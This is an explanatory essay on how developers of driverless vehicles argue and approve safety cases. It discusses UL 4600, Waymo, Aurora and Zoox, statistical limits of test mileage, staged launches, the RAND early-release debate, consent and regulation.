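Suppose a company claims that its vehicle is safe to operate without a safety driver in one district of a city, on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph. The top of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS causes fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same streets | Simulated outcomes of takeovers from two million supervised miles; local crash records | Other drivers react as they do in the simulation |
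| It avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles | 600 simulated scenarios, 30 of them repeated on a track | The scenarios cover the ways people cross here |
| It stops safely if a sensor or computer fails | Tests with deliberately introduced faults; analysis of the backups | No single event disables both a system and its backup |
| Remote staff can help a stuck vehicle without creating new dangers | Drills; measured communication delays | The mobile network is working |
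| The company will notice and act if a claim proves false | Incident reviews; a rehearsed plan for grounding the fleet | The vehicles record the events that matter |

The pedestrian claim divides into three smaller claims, that the ADS detects a person soon after they become visible, brakes hard enough, and approaches parked vans slowly enough for braking to work. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim even if the evidence for it is accurate. Suppose every dummy in the track tests was the size of an adult. The results may be correct, but they do not support the claim for children, who are harder to see behind a van. The company could repeat the tests with smaller dummies, or narrow the claim by keeping its vehicles away from schools at certain hours. If it does neither, the claim about the whole district also lacks full support.

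Reviewers also have to compare assumptions across rows. A power cut could turn off the traffic lights, bring down the mobile network and leave dozens of cars waiting for help at the same time. A reviewer who checked each row separately might accept all five and miss this combination.

Removing the driver makes the safety case much longer, because the company can no longer rely on the driver to steer to the kerb if sensors fail. Aurora (2022), which develops driverless trucks, had about 200 claims in its case for testing on public roads with an operator aboard and almost 500 in its case for driving without one. The number rises to about 550 when customers own and run the vehicles. A few claims no longer apply once there is no operator. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example of a claim that only qualified operators can get the vehicle's keys.

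A case of this size cannot depend on every claim being true, as a mathematical proof does. If each of 500 claims independently had a 99.9% chance of being true, there would be only about a 61% chance that all of them were. Many false claims, such as one about how training records are filed, would do little harm. A good case gives several independent reasons for its most important claims, but somebody still has to judge which claims are the most important.

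### What UL 4600 requires

The main standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories publishes for autonomous products. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

According to Salem and colleagues, UL 4600 deals with risk more explicitly than the automotive standards do. A company must identify and document the relevant hazards. It must also calculate the probability of an incident, and its confidence in that figure, for the entire chain of causes.

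In the example above, suppose someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle into the car's path once every 10,000 miles. If the ADS fails to stop in one of 5,000 such cases, and half of those pedestrians cannot jump clear, the car will hit someone once every 100 million miles. But 600 simulated scenarios without a collision are too few to show that the failure rate is that low. Even if they were a fair sample of real encounters, the rule of three would support only a failure rate below one in 200. The company could be confident only that the car hits a pedestrian less than once every four million miles. A reader who saw only the first calculation might think the evidence was 25 times as strong as it is.

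UL 4600 sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk. As Favarò and colleagues quote it in their 2023 paper, the standard defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk "as determined in the safety case". One company could therefore set a target of one death per 100 million miles and another one death per billion, and each could build a case around its own figure. A reviewer might find the first figure uncompelling, but could not cite a limit in the standard to reject it. This flexibility helps the standard cover very different products, but the public learns little about a vehicle's safety from a company's statement that it follows UL 4600 unless the company also discloses the risk it accepted.

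### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo distinguishes its safety case from its Safety Framework, the methods it uses to approve releases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the safety case documents these methods and tests whether they work. The release criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 are part of both. Reviewers apply them to each new release, and the safety case has a branch for each criterion, where Waymo argues that the criterion is reasonable and that its method can show whether a release meets it. No other developer has published as full an account of its release review.

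The twelve criteria measure four kinds of thing:

| What they measure | Criteria |
|---|---|
| How often and how badly the vehicle is likely to crash | Predicted collision risk; collision avoidance testing; high-severity assessment; interactions with vulnerable road users |
| How it behaves in everyday traffic | Compliance with traffic rules; impeded progress |
| Whether engineers have found and dealt with hazards | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation; conservative severity estimates; risk management |
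| Whether the company can respond to new dangers | Field safety |

The hazard criteria partly measure how much engineering work is complete. For system safety, engineers estimate how likely each cause of a hazard is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then add protection wherever the risk exceeds a target. Reviewers track what share of these analyses are finished. For conservative severity estimates, engineers rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. If a bug made the car clip a traffic cone, they might have to consider what would have happened if a child had been standing there.

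Reviewers compare a release's predicted collision risk, which combines real and simulated crashes, with the risk for both human drivers and earlier releases. Suppose people have three injury crashes per million miles, the previous release had 0.6, and the new release is predicted to have 0.8. The new release is much safer than people but may be worse than the software it replaces. Reviewers therefore look at how certain the estimates are and how the vehicle handles particular types of interaction, and they try to link any change in performance to specific engineering work. They also consider the size of the deployment, because 0.8 injury crashes per million miles means eight over ten million miles and 80 over 100 million.

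Minor crashes dominate any overall collision rate, so the high-severity assessment separately covers situations that could badly injure someone. Reviewers ask how well Waymo's list covers the foreseeable ones, how quickly new ones are still appearing, and how the ADS performs in them. Where needed, they also check the ADS both when it starts a conflict and when it responds to one, whereas the collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts. Waymo prioritizes situations that make up more than a certain share of their group, but the published criterion gives that share only as "X%". If X is high, Waymo could take a long time to address a rare but deadly situation.

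Risk management covers behaviour that nobody wrote a proper requirement for. Suppose a car cuts into a funeral procession because its designers never considered one. Engineers compare what the car did with what it should have done, and rate the risk by likelihood and severity. If the risk is still above "very low" after they add protection, it becomes an escalated issue. Someone must review and approve the issue, and the company must resolve it within a set time. As published, the criterion does not require every escalated issue to be closed by the day of release.

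Small risks can add up. Suppose Waymo rated 300 separate problems as very low risk, and each would cause one serious injury per billion miles. Together they would cause one about every 3.3 million miles. Waymo sets its risk levels with reference to crash rates, which should help, but that does not give the combined risk of all the problems.

Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum of risks from so many different sources is "not currently achievable". Instead, reviewers combine numbers and expert judgements from several methods, so that they may find with one method what they miss with another. The difficulty is real, since nobody knows, for example, how many injuries per million miles to assign to an unfinished cybersecurity analysis. The predicted collision rate is the nearest thing Waymo has to a total, but it covers only the vehicle's driving behaviour. Reviewers have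 to weigh hardware, and operations such as remote assistance, separately.

The 2025 paper describes what Waymo measures but leaves out the targets, so readers often cannot tell what result Waymo requires. Waymo has described elsewhere how it sets some of these targets.

### Who approves a release at Waymo

Each method has an owner, a technical expert who oversees it and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff considers these reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. Before each evaluation begins, the owners propose targets, the committee recommends them, and the board approves or changes them.

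The board can accept a release, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog or limiting how far the fleet may drive in a particular city. Separate reviews check whether support staff and incident teams are ready for what the new software makes possible, such as motorway driving.

Waymo often introduces new measures for information only and adds them to the formal review once staff have gained experience with them. This prevents an unreliable measure from blocking a good release. However, when a new method reveals a real danger, reviewers may at first give its results less weight than those of an older method that missed it.

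### Aurora's claims and Zoox's total

Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", which it divides into five claims. Three are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation, when something fails, and when people misuse it or something unavoidable happens. The other two are that the company resolves the safety problems it identifies and that it is trustworthy. Aurora has published the top four levels of this structure. Below those levels, teams supply product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, such as an internal audit showing that staff followed the test procedure. Aurora's Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve, restrict or postpone an operation.

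While Waymo's reviewers weigh the criteria together, Aurora promised not to launch until it had closed its safety case. At the end of October 2024, Aurora reported that the case was 97% closed. This figure measures progress, not the probability that the truck was safe. If each of about 500 claims counted equally, around 15 would still have been open, and those might have been the hardest. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reports that the company closed the case before it began driverless operations.

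Because every claim must be closed, a strong result in one area can't compensate for missing evidence in another. But Aurora decides what evidence is enough to close a claim, and the five published claims include no figure for "acceptably safe". Aurora has since worked with other members of an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, on guidance about the lowest-level claims. These are detailed statements that must be backed by hard evidence, and they are the claims outsiders would most need to see.

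Zoox, the Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, tries to calculate its total risk, which Waymo considers unachievable. "We add all the risk up," Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, says in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox published its framework in August 2026, and CleanTechnica reposted it as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). The framework combines the risks from driving software, the physical vehicle and operations to estimate how many miles the fleet will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The total must meet the company's targets before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations.

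Suppose the software causes one injury every two million miles, hardware faults cause one every 20 million, and operational mistakes cause one every ten million. The rates are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1 injuries per million miles, which add up to 0.65, or one injury about every 1.5 million miles. The sum is simple, but estimating each rate is difficult. Zoox includes errors by its remote staff and faults in their tools, although such events are hard to predict. If the operations rate were really ten times as high, the fleet would injure someone about every 650,000 miles.

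Zoox estimates the risk from its software partly by searching simulations for conditions in which the vehicle is likely to collide, then weighting the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. It compares the total with human crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses. Before clearing software for driverless use, Zoox also tests it in modified ordinary cars with human drivers watching. The robotaxi has a different body and no driver's seat, so using this evidence in the safety case assumes that those differences do not matter or that the company has allowed for them.

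Hommes told Axios that three million miles of real driving had given the company high confidence in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to check, but the mileage alone cannot justify high confidence about deaths. Even if no one had died in those three million miles, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 100 per 100 million miles, roughly 90 times the US average.

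Zoox accepts that its total is not sufficient, because a very rare situation may barely affect it even if the vehicle handles that situation badly. The company therefore also requires the robotaxi to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in a set of simulated rare conflicts. It follows ISO 26262 for the physical vehicle and tracks near misses and traffic violations. Zoox and Waymo disagree less in practice than their statements suggest, since both use crash estimates alongside evidence that cannot be included in those estimates. Zoox's fixed limit on the total is easier to enforce, while Waymo's approach avoids putting a precise number on something nobody can estimate well.

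Neither company lets the public check the result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but does not define "significantly" or publish the figure its fleet has reached. The phrase could describe a vehicle that is 20% safer or one that is ten times as safe.

### Independent assessment

At all three companies, the people who approve the launch work for the company that wants to launch. They may be careful and honest and still find it hard to reject years of their colleagues' work. Axios notes that the United States has no federal performance standard that could override their decision.

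Several developers have responded by hiring outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry standards and best practice. Aurora says an earlier audit of its safety organisation included interviews with staff up to the chief executive. In early 2026 Aurora hired the safety firm Edge Case to evaluate its safety case, and reports that Edge Case examined both the structure of the case and its claims.

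Auditors can find a missing claim or a procedure that nobody follows. But a well-organised case with a lax limit on risk could pass an audit of its structure, and auditing a programme doesn't measure how dangerous the vehicle is. The company also chooses the auditor, pays for the work and writes the announcement. When Gatik, another trucking company, commissioned an audit of its case for removing drivers, it went further and said it would make the findings public, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024). An audit is more informative if the public can read its criticisms as well as its conclusion.

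The auditor could also check targets that Waymo does not disclose. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which would stop staff from choosing a limit that the release already meets, but the only public evidence for this is Waymo's own account. Outsiders cannot tell whether the target for a new release is as strict as the last one, or whether the board relaxed it after a disappointing test. If Waymo gave its dated targets to an auditor before testing began, the auditor could confirm that they had not changed, even if they stayed confidential, although this would not show that they were strict enough.

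### Arguments written to persuade

A safety case is meant to convince a reader, so its writers have a reason to look for favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2023 paper, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A company might decide to launch and then assemble the case, leaving out evidence that does not support the decision. In the earlier fragment, a writer trying to support the pedestrian claim would report 600 successful simulations, while one trying to refute it would ask about the height of the dummies.

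Waymo separates these roles to some extent. Certified safety experts who were independent of the people who developed or ran the methods led the team that wrote its safety case. The methods' owners then checked the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looked for bias. This is better than letting each team write its own defence. However, the reviewers all work inside the company, and describing the process does not show that it catches errors. Waymo could test that by planting flaws in a draft and counting how many the reviewers find.

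Combining evidence by judgement can also hide a weak result. If eleven reports are good and one is worrying, a committee may treat the worrying one as an exception, especially if its subject is hard to measure. Adding everything into one number does not solve this. Zoox's total counts harm to everyone, so fewer injuries to passengers could offset more injuries to cyclists. Its separate collision avoidance tests, which focus on people outside the car, offer some protection. Under either approach, a company could require a written explanation whenever it approves a release despite a weak result on an important item.

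### When a claim proves false

Companies also argue that they will find their mistakes after release. Field safety is one of Waymo's twelve criteria, and staff can suspend all or part of the service if a new danger appears. Zoox also says it may restrict, pause or ground its fleet.

Zoox had to correct such a mistake shortly before it published its framework. One of its robotaxis failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, and the company recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update the software. According to The Next Web, this was its fourth software recall in about 13 months. The correction reached the whole fleet, an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but it came only after a vehicle had driven into danger. If the safety case had not considered heavy smoke, Zoox's calculated total would have left out that hazard.

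Monitoring is more credible when the company is not the only one doing it. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, exempted Zoox from rules that require human controls so it could run a paid service. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that Zoox must tell the agency about crashes and inappropriate stops, and that the agency can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. These reports could show whether the figures Zoox predicted before release were right, provided that NHTSA can compare the two.

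## Starting small, and the cost of waiting

A company can argue its safety case carefully and still be wrong about the vehicle. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail, and argue that risk estimates should include the chance of such a failure. Strigini illustrates this with new airliners. Suppose 90% of certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger who boards a newly certified model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the models that regulators should have rejected.

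The same calculation applies to a robotaxi. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that the car is ten times as safe as a human driver, but see a 10% chance that it is a hundred times as dangerous. The expected death rate is then about ten times the human rate, almost entirely because of that 10% chance. The company cannot remove this doubt before launch, but it can limit how many miles the cars drive while the doubt remains.

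### What a small launch limits, and what it teaches

At ten times the human rate, a fleet would cause 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. A cap of one million miles therefore limits expected deaths to about 0.11. A company that would accept only 0.01 expected deaths at this pessimistic rate would have to stop at about 92,000 miles.

The cap also limits what the company can learn. By the rule of three, a million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 275 times the rate for human drivers.

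| Driverless miles | Expected deaths at ten times the human rate | Upper limit on the death rate after no deaths, as a multiple of the human rate | Reported injuries expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 2,750 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 275 | 0.8 |
| 10 million | 1.1 | 27 | 8 |
| 100 million | 11 | 2.7 | 77 |

A first million miles without a death does help to rule out the most dangerous vehicles. A car a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver has only a 34% chance of achieving this, so the reviewers' doubt would fall from 10% to about 4%. If they had instead feared a car only ten times as dangerous, their doubt would fall to just about 9%.

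They would learn much more from a death. If someone died in the first million miles, the probability that the car was ten times as dangerous as a human driver would rise from 10% to about 91%, because a car ten times as safe would almost never kill anyone so soon.

### Stages and stopping conditions

In a staged release, the company increases exposure in steps and decides in advance what must happen before each step. Each of Waymo's approvals, for example, applies to a particular vehicle, ODD, set of locations and fleet size, as Favarò and colleagues explain.

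Different limits reduce different risks. A cap on miles limits the total expected harm, while a cap on the number of cars limits how many can fail at once. Ten cars driving 100,000 miles each and 1,000 cars driving 1,000 miles each cover the same distance, but a faulty update could affect a hundred times as many cars in the second fleet. A lower top speed makes crashes less severe, since a car at 25 mph has about half the kinetic energy it has at 35 mph. Keeping the cars out of snow avoids a condition for which there may be little evidence, but the company then learns nothing about driving in snow and has to start small again when it begins.

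It also helps to change one condition at a time. If a company adds motorways, heavy rain and a second city in the same month and collisions then rise, it may not be able to tell which change caused the increase.

A company can base the first increases on injuries, which are common enough to reveal a very dangerous fleet early. Suppose it stops if its cars are involved in three reported injuries within the first million miles. A fleet with the human injury rate would trigger this rule about 4% of the time, and a fleet ten times as bad would trigger it 98% of the time. The rule would miss a vehicle that rarely injures people but often kills those it does injure, so the company also needs to stop after any single event that reveals a serious danger, such as a car driving through a red light without braking.

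A stopping rule only works if the company notices the event and acts quickly. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could cover another 17 million miles before anyone reacted if its managers reviewed serious events once a month. Before restarting, the company should have to find the cause and test the correction, because a few weeks without another crash prove very little.

Junietz and colleagues describe a "risk-limited introduction", in which the manufacturer restricts the number of vehicles and watches their performance in the field. They would let automated vehicles add some risk at first, up to one standard deviation of the usual variation in the fatal crash rate, or about 23 more fatal crashes a year on German motorways. Once automated vehicles had replaced all others, the rate would have to be well below the existing trend. They reason that society should not accept a noticeable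 increase in risk. But 23 more fatal crashes a year would kill at least 23 people, even if the increase were too small to notice in national statistics, so this is a weak justification for a risk that the manufacturer could avoid.

### How fast a fleet can grow

A company also needs to know how large the next step can be. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely the fleet is to get through the next stage without a mishap, which is an easier question than what its lifetime death rate will be. A mishap can be any event the company wants to avoid, such as a fatal crash caused by the ADS.

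Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a probability *P* that the vehicle has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, its mishap rate is unknown. Let *y* be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have completed all the driving so far without a mishap, and let the next stage be *k* times as long as that driving. The probability of completing the next stage safely is then

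[*P* + (1 − *P*) × *y*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *y*]

The method uses the value of *y* that makes this probability lowest. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that there is no fault, the fleet has driven 100,000 miles without a mishap, and the company wants to drive 500,000 more, so *k* is 5. The worst case is a faulty vehicle with a 69% chance of completing the first 100,000 miles without a mishap. The clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 7.1%. A faulty vehicle would have an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 500,000 miles, so the overall risk of a mishap over that distance is at most 6%.

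The distance the company can justify driving grows in proportion to the distance it has already driven safely. The table gives the *P* needed for three levels of confidence. The last column applies to a fleet that has grown at a constant rate since launch and continues to do so.

| Next stage as a multiple of past driving (*k*) | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% | *P* for 99% | Time covered, as a multiple of time since launch |
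|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.1 |

An assessor who starts with only 50% confidence can be 95% confident about a stage a fifth as long as the driving so far. To be 95% confident about a stage ten times as long as the driving so far, the assessor must have been 93% confident before the launch.

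A growing fleet uses up the justified distance faster. With steady growth, the time covered is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time since launch, so a year of safe driving with *k* = 5 covers about 17 more months instead of the five years a fixed fleet would get. If the company quadruples production after five years, the period it can justify falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. Bishop and his co-authors suggest phasing such increases. In their example of automated vehicles on closed sites, a pilot fleet of five operates for two years and then grows by ten vehicles a month, which reduces the justified period to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

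Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that a car may have no dangerous faults is implausible on public roads. They suggest an approximation for the first million kilometres. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the car has no more than one mishap per 100 million kilometres, roughly one and a half times the US death rate, and requires 90% confidence in each stage. Then *k* is 3. The company can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 car-months support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

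The example does not cover the first month, when there is no past driving to multiply by three. Given the assessor's doubt, the risk of a mishap in that month could be as high as 20%, twice the company's limit, so the company needs other evidence that the car is not extremely dangerous. The guarantee is also weak. Nine cars would drive about 390,000 kilometres in the last stage, and human drivers would have about a 0.3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. With a 10% limit, the company still cannot rule out a risk nearly 40 times as high.

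Like the calculations from test miles, the method assumes that the vehicle and its conditions stay the same. It also requires past driving to be representative of future driving, and a single test car cannot provide a representative sample for a fleet that will serve several regions.

After one mishap, the method gives no confidence in further driving. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation, because an acceptably safe car should not kill anyone in its first 100,000 kilometres. This defence fails for a large fleet, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 50% chance of a death within 64 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet would drive in 16 weeks at its February 2026 pace. The method suits the first months after a company removes the safety driver, but the company needs a different one before its fleet is large enough that some deaths are likely.

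### The RAND argument against waiting

Slow growth means more road deaths if driverless cars are safer than the people they would replace. Kalra and Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* and documented the model behind it in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). They estimated road deaths over several decades in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly automated vehicles spread and improve. They compared releasing the vehicles to consumers once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

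Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term cases and every long-term case in the RAND study. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. *RAND Study Urges Early Adoption of Self-Driving Cars to Save Lives*, from the law firm Chaffin Luhana, describes two of the scenarios. With early release, the cars drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, become 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. If release is delayed until 2040, they save about 580,000.

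A much simpler calculation shows where such a difference comes from. It assumes that 35,000 people would die on the roads each year without automated cars, and that the automated share of miles grows steadily. Each row covers 50 years.

| Scenario | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, improving to 90% over 15 years; 80% of miles after 40 years | 735,000 |
| The same release, but the cars never become more than 10% safer | 84,000 |
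| Release in year 20 at 90% safer; 80% of miles after 30 more years | 378,000 |
| Release in year 15 at 90% safer; 80% of miles after 30 more years | 504,000 |

The first and third rows have almost the same ratio as the two RAND scenarios. In the second, where the cars do not improve, early release saves far fewer lives than waiting. Even in the first row, only about 50,000 of the lives saved come in the first 15 years. The argument for early release therefore depends mostly on later improvement and a larger fleet, and very little on the initial 10%.

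A company's first launch might have a hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. Over those five million miles, human drivers would kill about 0.05 people. If the cars are 10% safer, they save about 0.005 lives a year. If they are ten times as dangerous, they cause about 0.5 additional deaths. Counting only that year's deaths, the launch would be worthwhile only if the chance of the cars being that dangerous were below about 1%. If the chance is higher, the company has to justify the launch by what it makes possible later.

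### Testing the premises

The RAND comparison requires someone to know when the cars have become 10% safer. By the formula Kalra had published with Paddock a year earlier, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles. In practice, a regulator that adopted the 10% rule would release cars believed to be 10% safer, and some of them would be worse than human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that the 2018 death in Tempe came much sooner than expected from the human fatality rate, and they consider this a reason to worry about the early risks of hurried development.

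The next premise is that the cars improve faster once they are released. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares the cars with new human drivers, whom society allows on the road with fairly modest skills because they need practice. She expects the cars to improve by meeting "all sorts of weird scenarios".

But a car can also meet strange situations with a safety driver aboard. Its sensors record the same mattress in the road, and Waymo used takeovers from supervised driving to improve its software. If a safety driver costs £1 a mile, as in the earlier ALARP example, ten million supervised miles cost an extra £10 million. That is a substantial expense, so early release is partly a way of saving money. The argument about lives applies only if the company would drive fewer miles with safety drivers aboard.

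The company can learn some things only with the driver's seat empty, such as how pedestrians treat a car with nobody to make eye contact with, what passengers do when they are alone, and whether remote staff can free a stuck vehicle. It can learn much of this from a small fleet, so the learning premise supports a limited driverless launch better than it supports the general consumer release in the RAND scenarios.

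More driving does not guarantee improvement either. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may have diminishing returns or make the failure rate fluctuate without a lasting decline. If that happened, the result would look more like the table's second row than its first.

The third premise is that an early release gives the fleet a lasting head start. In the simple calculation, releasing now saves 231,000 more lives than releasing in year 15, and about 181,000 of those are saved after year 15 because the fleet is already larger by then. If buyers and cities adopted a proven vehicle more quickly, a later release would recover part of this loss. Growth has also been slow so far. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drives about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive, far below the scale at which most of the predicted lives would be saved.

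Kalra and Groves's case for early release also depends on the public tolerating the early deaths. Groves warned that an unprepared public might react so badly that "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years". If this happened five years after an early release, and the cars were 90% safer when they returned in year 25, they would save about 265,000 lives over the 50 years, fewer than waiting until year 20 would save. Early release would still be better on average than the 20-year wait unless the probability of such a backlash were above about 75%.

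Few people propose waiting 20 years, however. Delaying the whole early scenario by one year would result in about 25,000 more deaths. On the same figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a 20-year backlash by more than about five percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance accurately, and RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for building scenarios, describes the forces behind such projections as "deeply uncertain". The agreement among hundreds of RAND scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they can all share a doubtful premise.

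Human-driven cars may also become safer. If automatic braking and similar features cut the human death rate by 20%, an automated car that is 10% safer than today's drivers would be 12.5% more dangerous than human drivers with those features. In *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* (2023), AAA expects driver assistance to save lives but cautions against unrealistic expectations about how much and how soon. This possibility matters most for an automated car released with a small safety margin, since one that was 90% safer than today's drivers would still be far ahead.

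Together, these objections weaken the case for the 10% threshold more than they weaken the warning about delay. If the cars improve as RAND assumed, waiting for nearly perfect ones would probably lead to many avoidable deaths. But that does not justify launching a vehicle whose death rate might be many times that of human drivers, and it gives little reason to skip the small, monitored stages that could show a vehicle is that dangerous.

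### Risk without consent

Even if early release saves lives overall, some of the people it puts at risk never agreed to take part. Koopman and Widen object to shifting risk from future road users to present ones. They also ask how heavily to discount the future benefits, which are distant and uncertain. At 3% a year, a life saved in 40 years would count about 30% as much as a life saved today, and many people would reject discounting lives at all.

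One reply is that nobody consents to ordinary traffic risk either. A pedestrian has no say over whether the next driver is 17, half asleep or in a new model of lorry. If everyone on a street could veto a new kind of vehicle, none could use public roads. A legislature can accept the risk on the public's behalf, as it does when it sets the driving age. Pedestrians may also benefit later if driverless cars become safer than human drivers.

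A company's first driverless miles are still more like an experiment than like ordinary driving, even if the company believes that its cars are safe. Society knows roughly how dangerous young drivers are from a century of statistics, whereas a company launches its first driverless cars partly to find out how dangerous they are. A software fault also affects the whole fleet, not just one car as a learner's bad habit does. And the company could avoid much of the added risk by keeping a competent safety driver for longer.

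A cyclist who never drives already bears a risk from ordinary cars for other people's benefit. This makes a further argument less convincing, namely that motorists share both the risks and the benefits of driving, while a cyclist who never takes a robotaxi bears only the risk.

A limit on each person's added risk can address part of the objection. Junietz and colleagues would allow a user of an automated car on the motorway an annual risk of death of about 8.6 in a million, including the risk people already accept when they drive there. For people outside the car, they would allow an added annual risk of only 0.25 in a million. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a year at ten times the human death rate, half of the people killed are outside the car, and 50,000 people live along its routes. Each resident's added risk is then about 1.1 in a million a year. This is about 1% of an average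 American's annual risk of dying on the road, but more than four times the limit. To stay within the limit, the company could drive no more than about 230,000 miles a year in that district.

Where a company starts also matters. Koopman and Widen ask whether companies should test potentially defective vehicles in historically disadvantaged areas, where injured people may receive less compensation. They also ask whether higher levels of government should be able to stop a city from restricting driverless cars near active school zones. A company that chose its first streets because lawsuits there would be cheap would be exploiting residents who had no choice, even if it drove only a few miles.

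## Who has to be convinced before the driver is removed

A staged launch limits the harm if a company has misjudged its vehicle's safety, but the company usually sets the stages itself. The law determines whether anyone outside the company must agree before the first car runs without a safety driver. Legal systems differ in how safe the vehicle must be, what evidence the company must provide, and who decides whether that evidence is sufficient. The table compares the rules for a Level 4 passenger service using cars with ordinary controls.

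| Legal system | Required level of safety | Evidence needed first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No standard for driving; no defect that creates an unreasonable risk | None about driving | The company, though regulators can order a recall later |
| California | No unreasonable risk | Test miles, crash reports, description of a safety case | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
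| Texas | Able to obey traffic law and to stop safely after a failure | The company's written statement | The state's DMV, largely on the company's word |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk; one death per 10 million hours as an indicative figure | Documents, tests, audit of safety management | A national approval authority |
| UN regulation of 2026 | No unreasonable risk | Safety case, tests, audit of safety management | An approval authority in a country that applies it |
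| Great Britain | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Depends on principles that the government must issue | The transport secretary |

### American federal law

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states regulate how people use them. No federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. Under the federal rule, as summarised in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the manufacturer must certify that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards or obtain an exemption from NHTSA.

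Self-certification works for brakes because the standard describes a test with a measurable result. The manufacturer certifies the result, and NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test. No federal standard sets such a test for driving. If a company fits an ADS to a car with a steering wheel and pedals, federal law lets it leave the driver's seat empty without NHTSA's approval.

NHTSA can act afterwards, because a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. To order one, the agency has to show that the defect exists, whereas a company applying for a permit has to show that its vehicle is safe.

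A vehicle without human controls does need federal permission, because it breaks standards written for human drivers. Zoox asked for an exemption from eight of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon’s Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle*. The approval, granted in July 2026, lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, The Straits Times reports. Zoox may not sell the vehicles. It must keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles operate. It also needs state and local approval before charging passengers.

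In granting the exemption, NHTSA found Zoox's robotaxi as safe as a vehicle that meets the waived standards. Those standards concern equipment such as mirrors and pedals, so the exemption is not a federal finding that the robotaxi drives well. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said the vehicle exceeded those requirements but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". NHTSA plans to check this through reports after launch. Zoox would not have needed this review if it had put the same software in an ordinary car.

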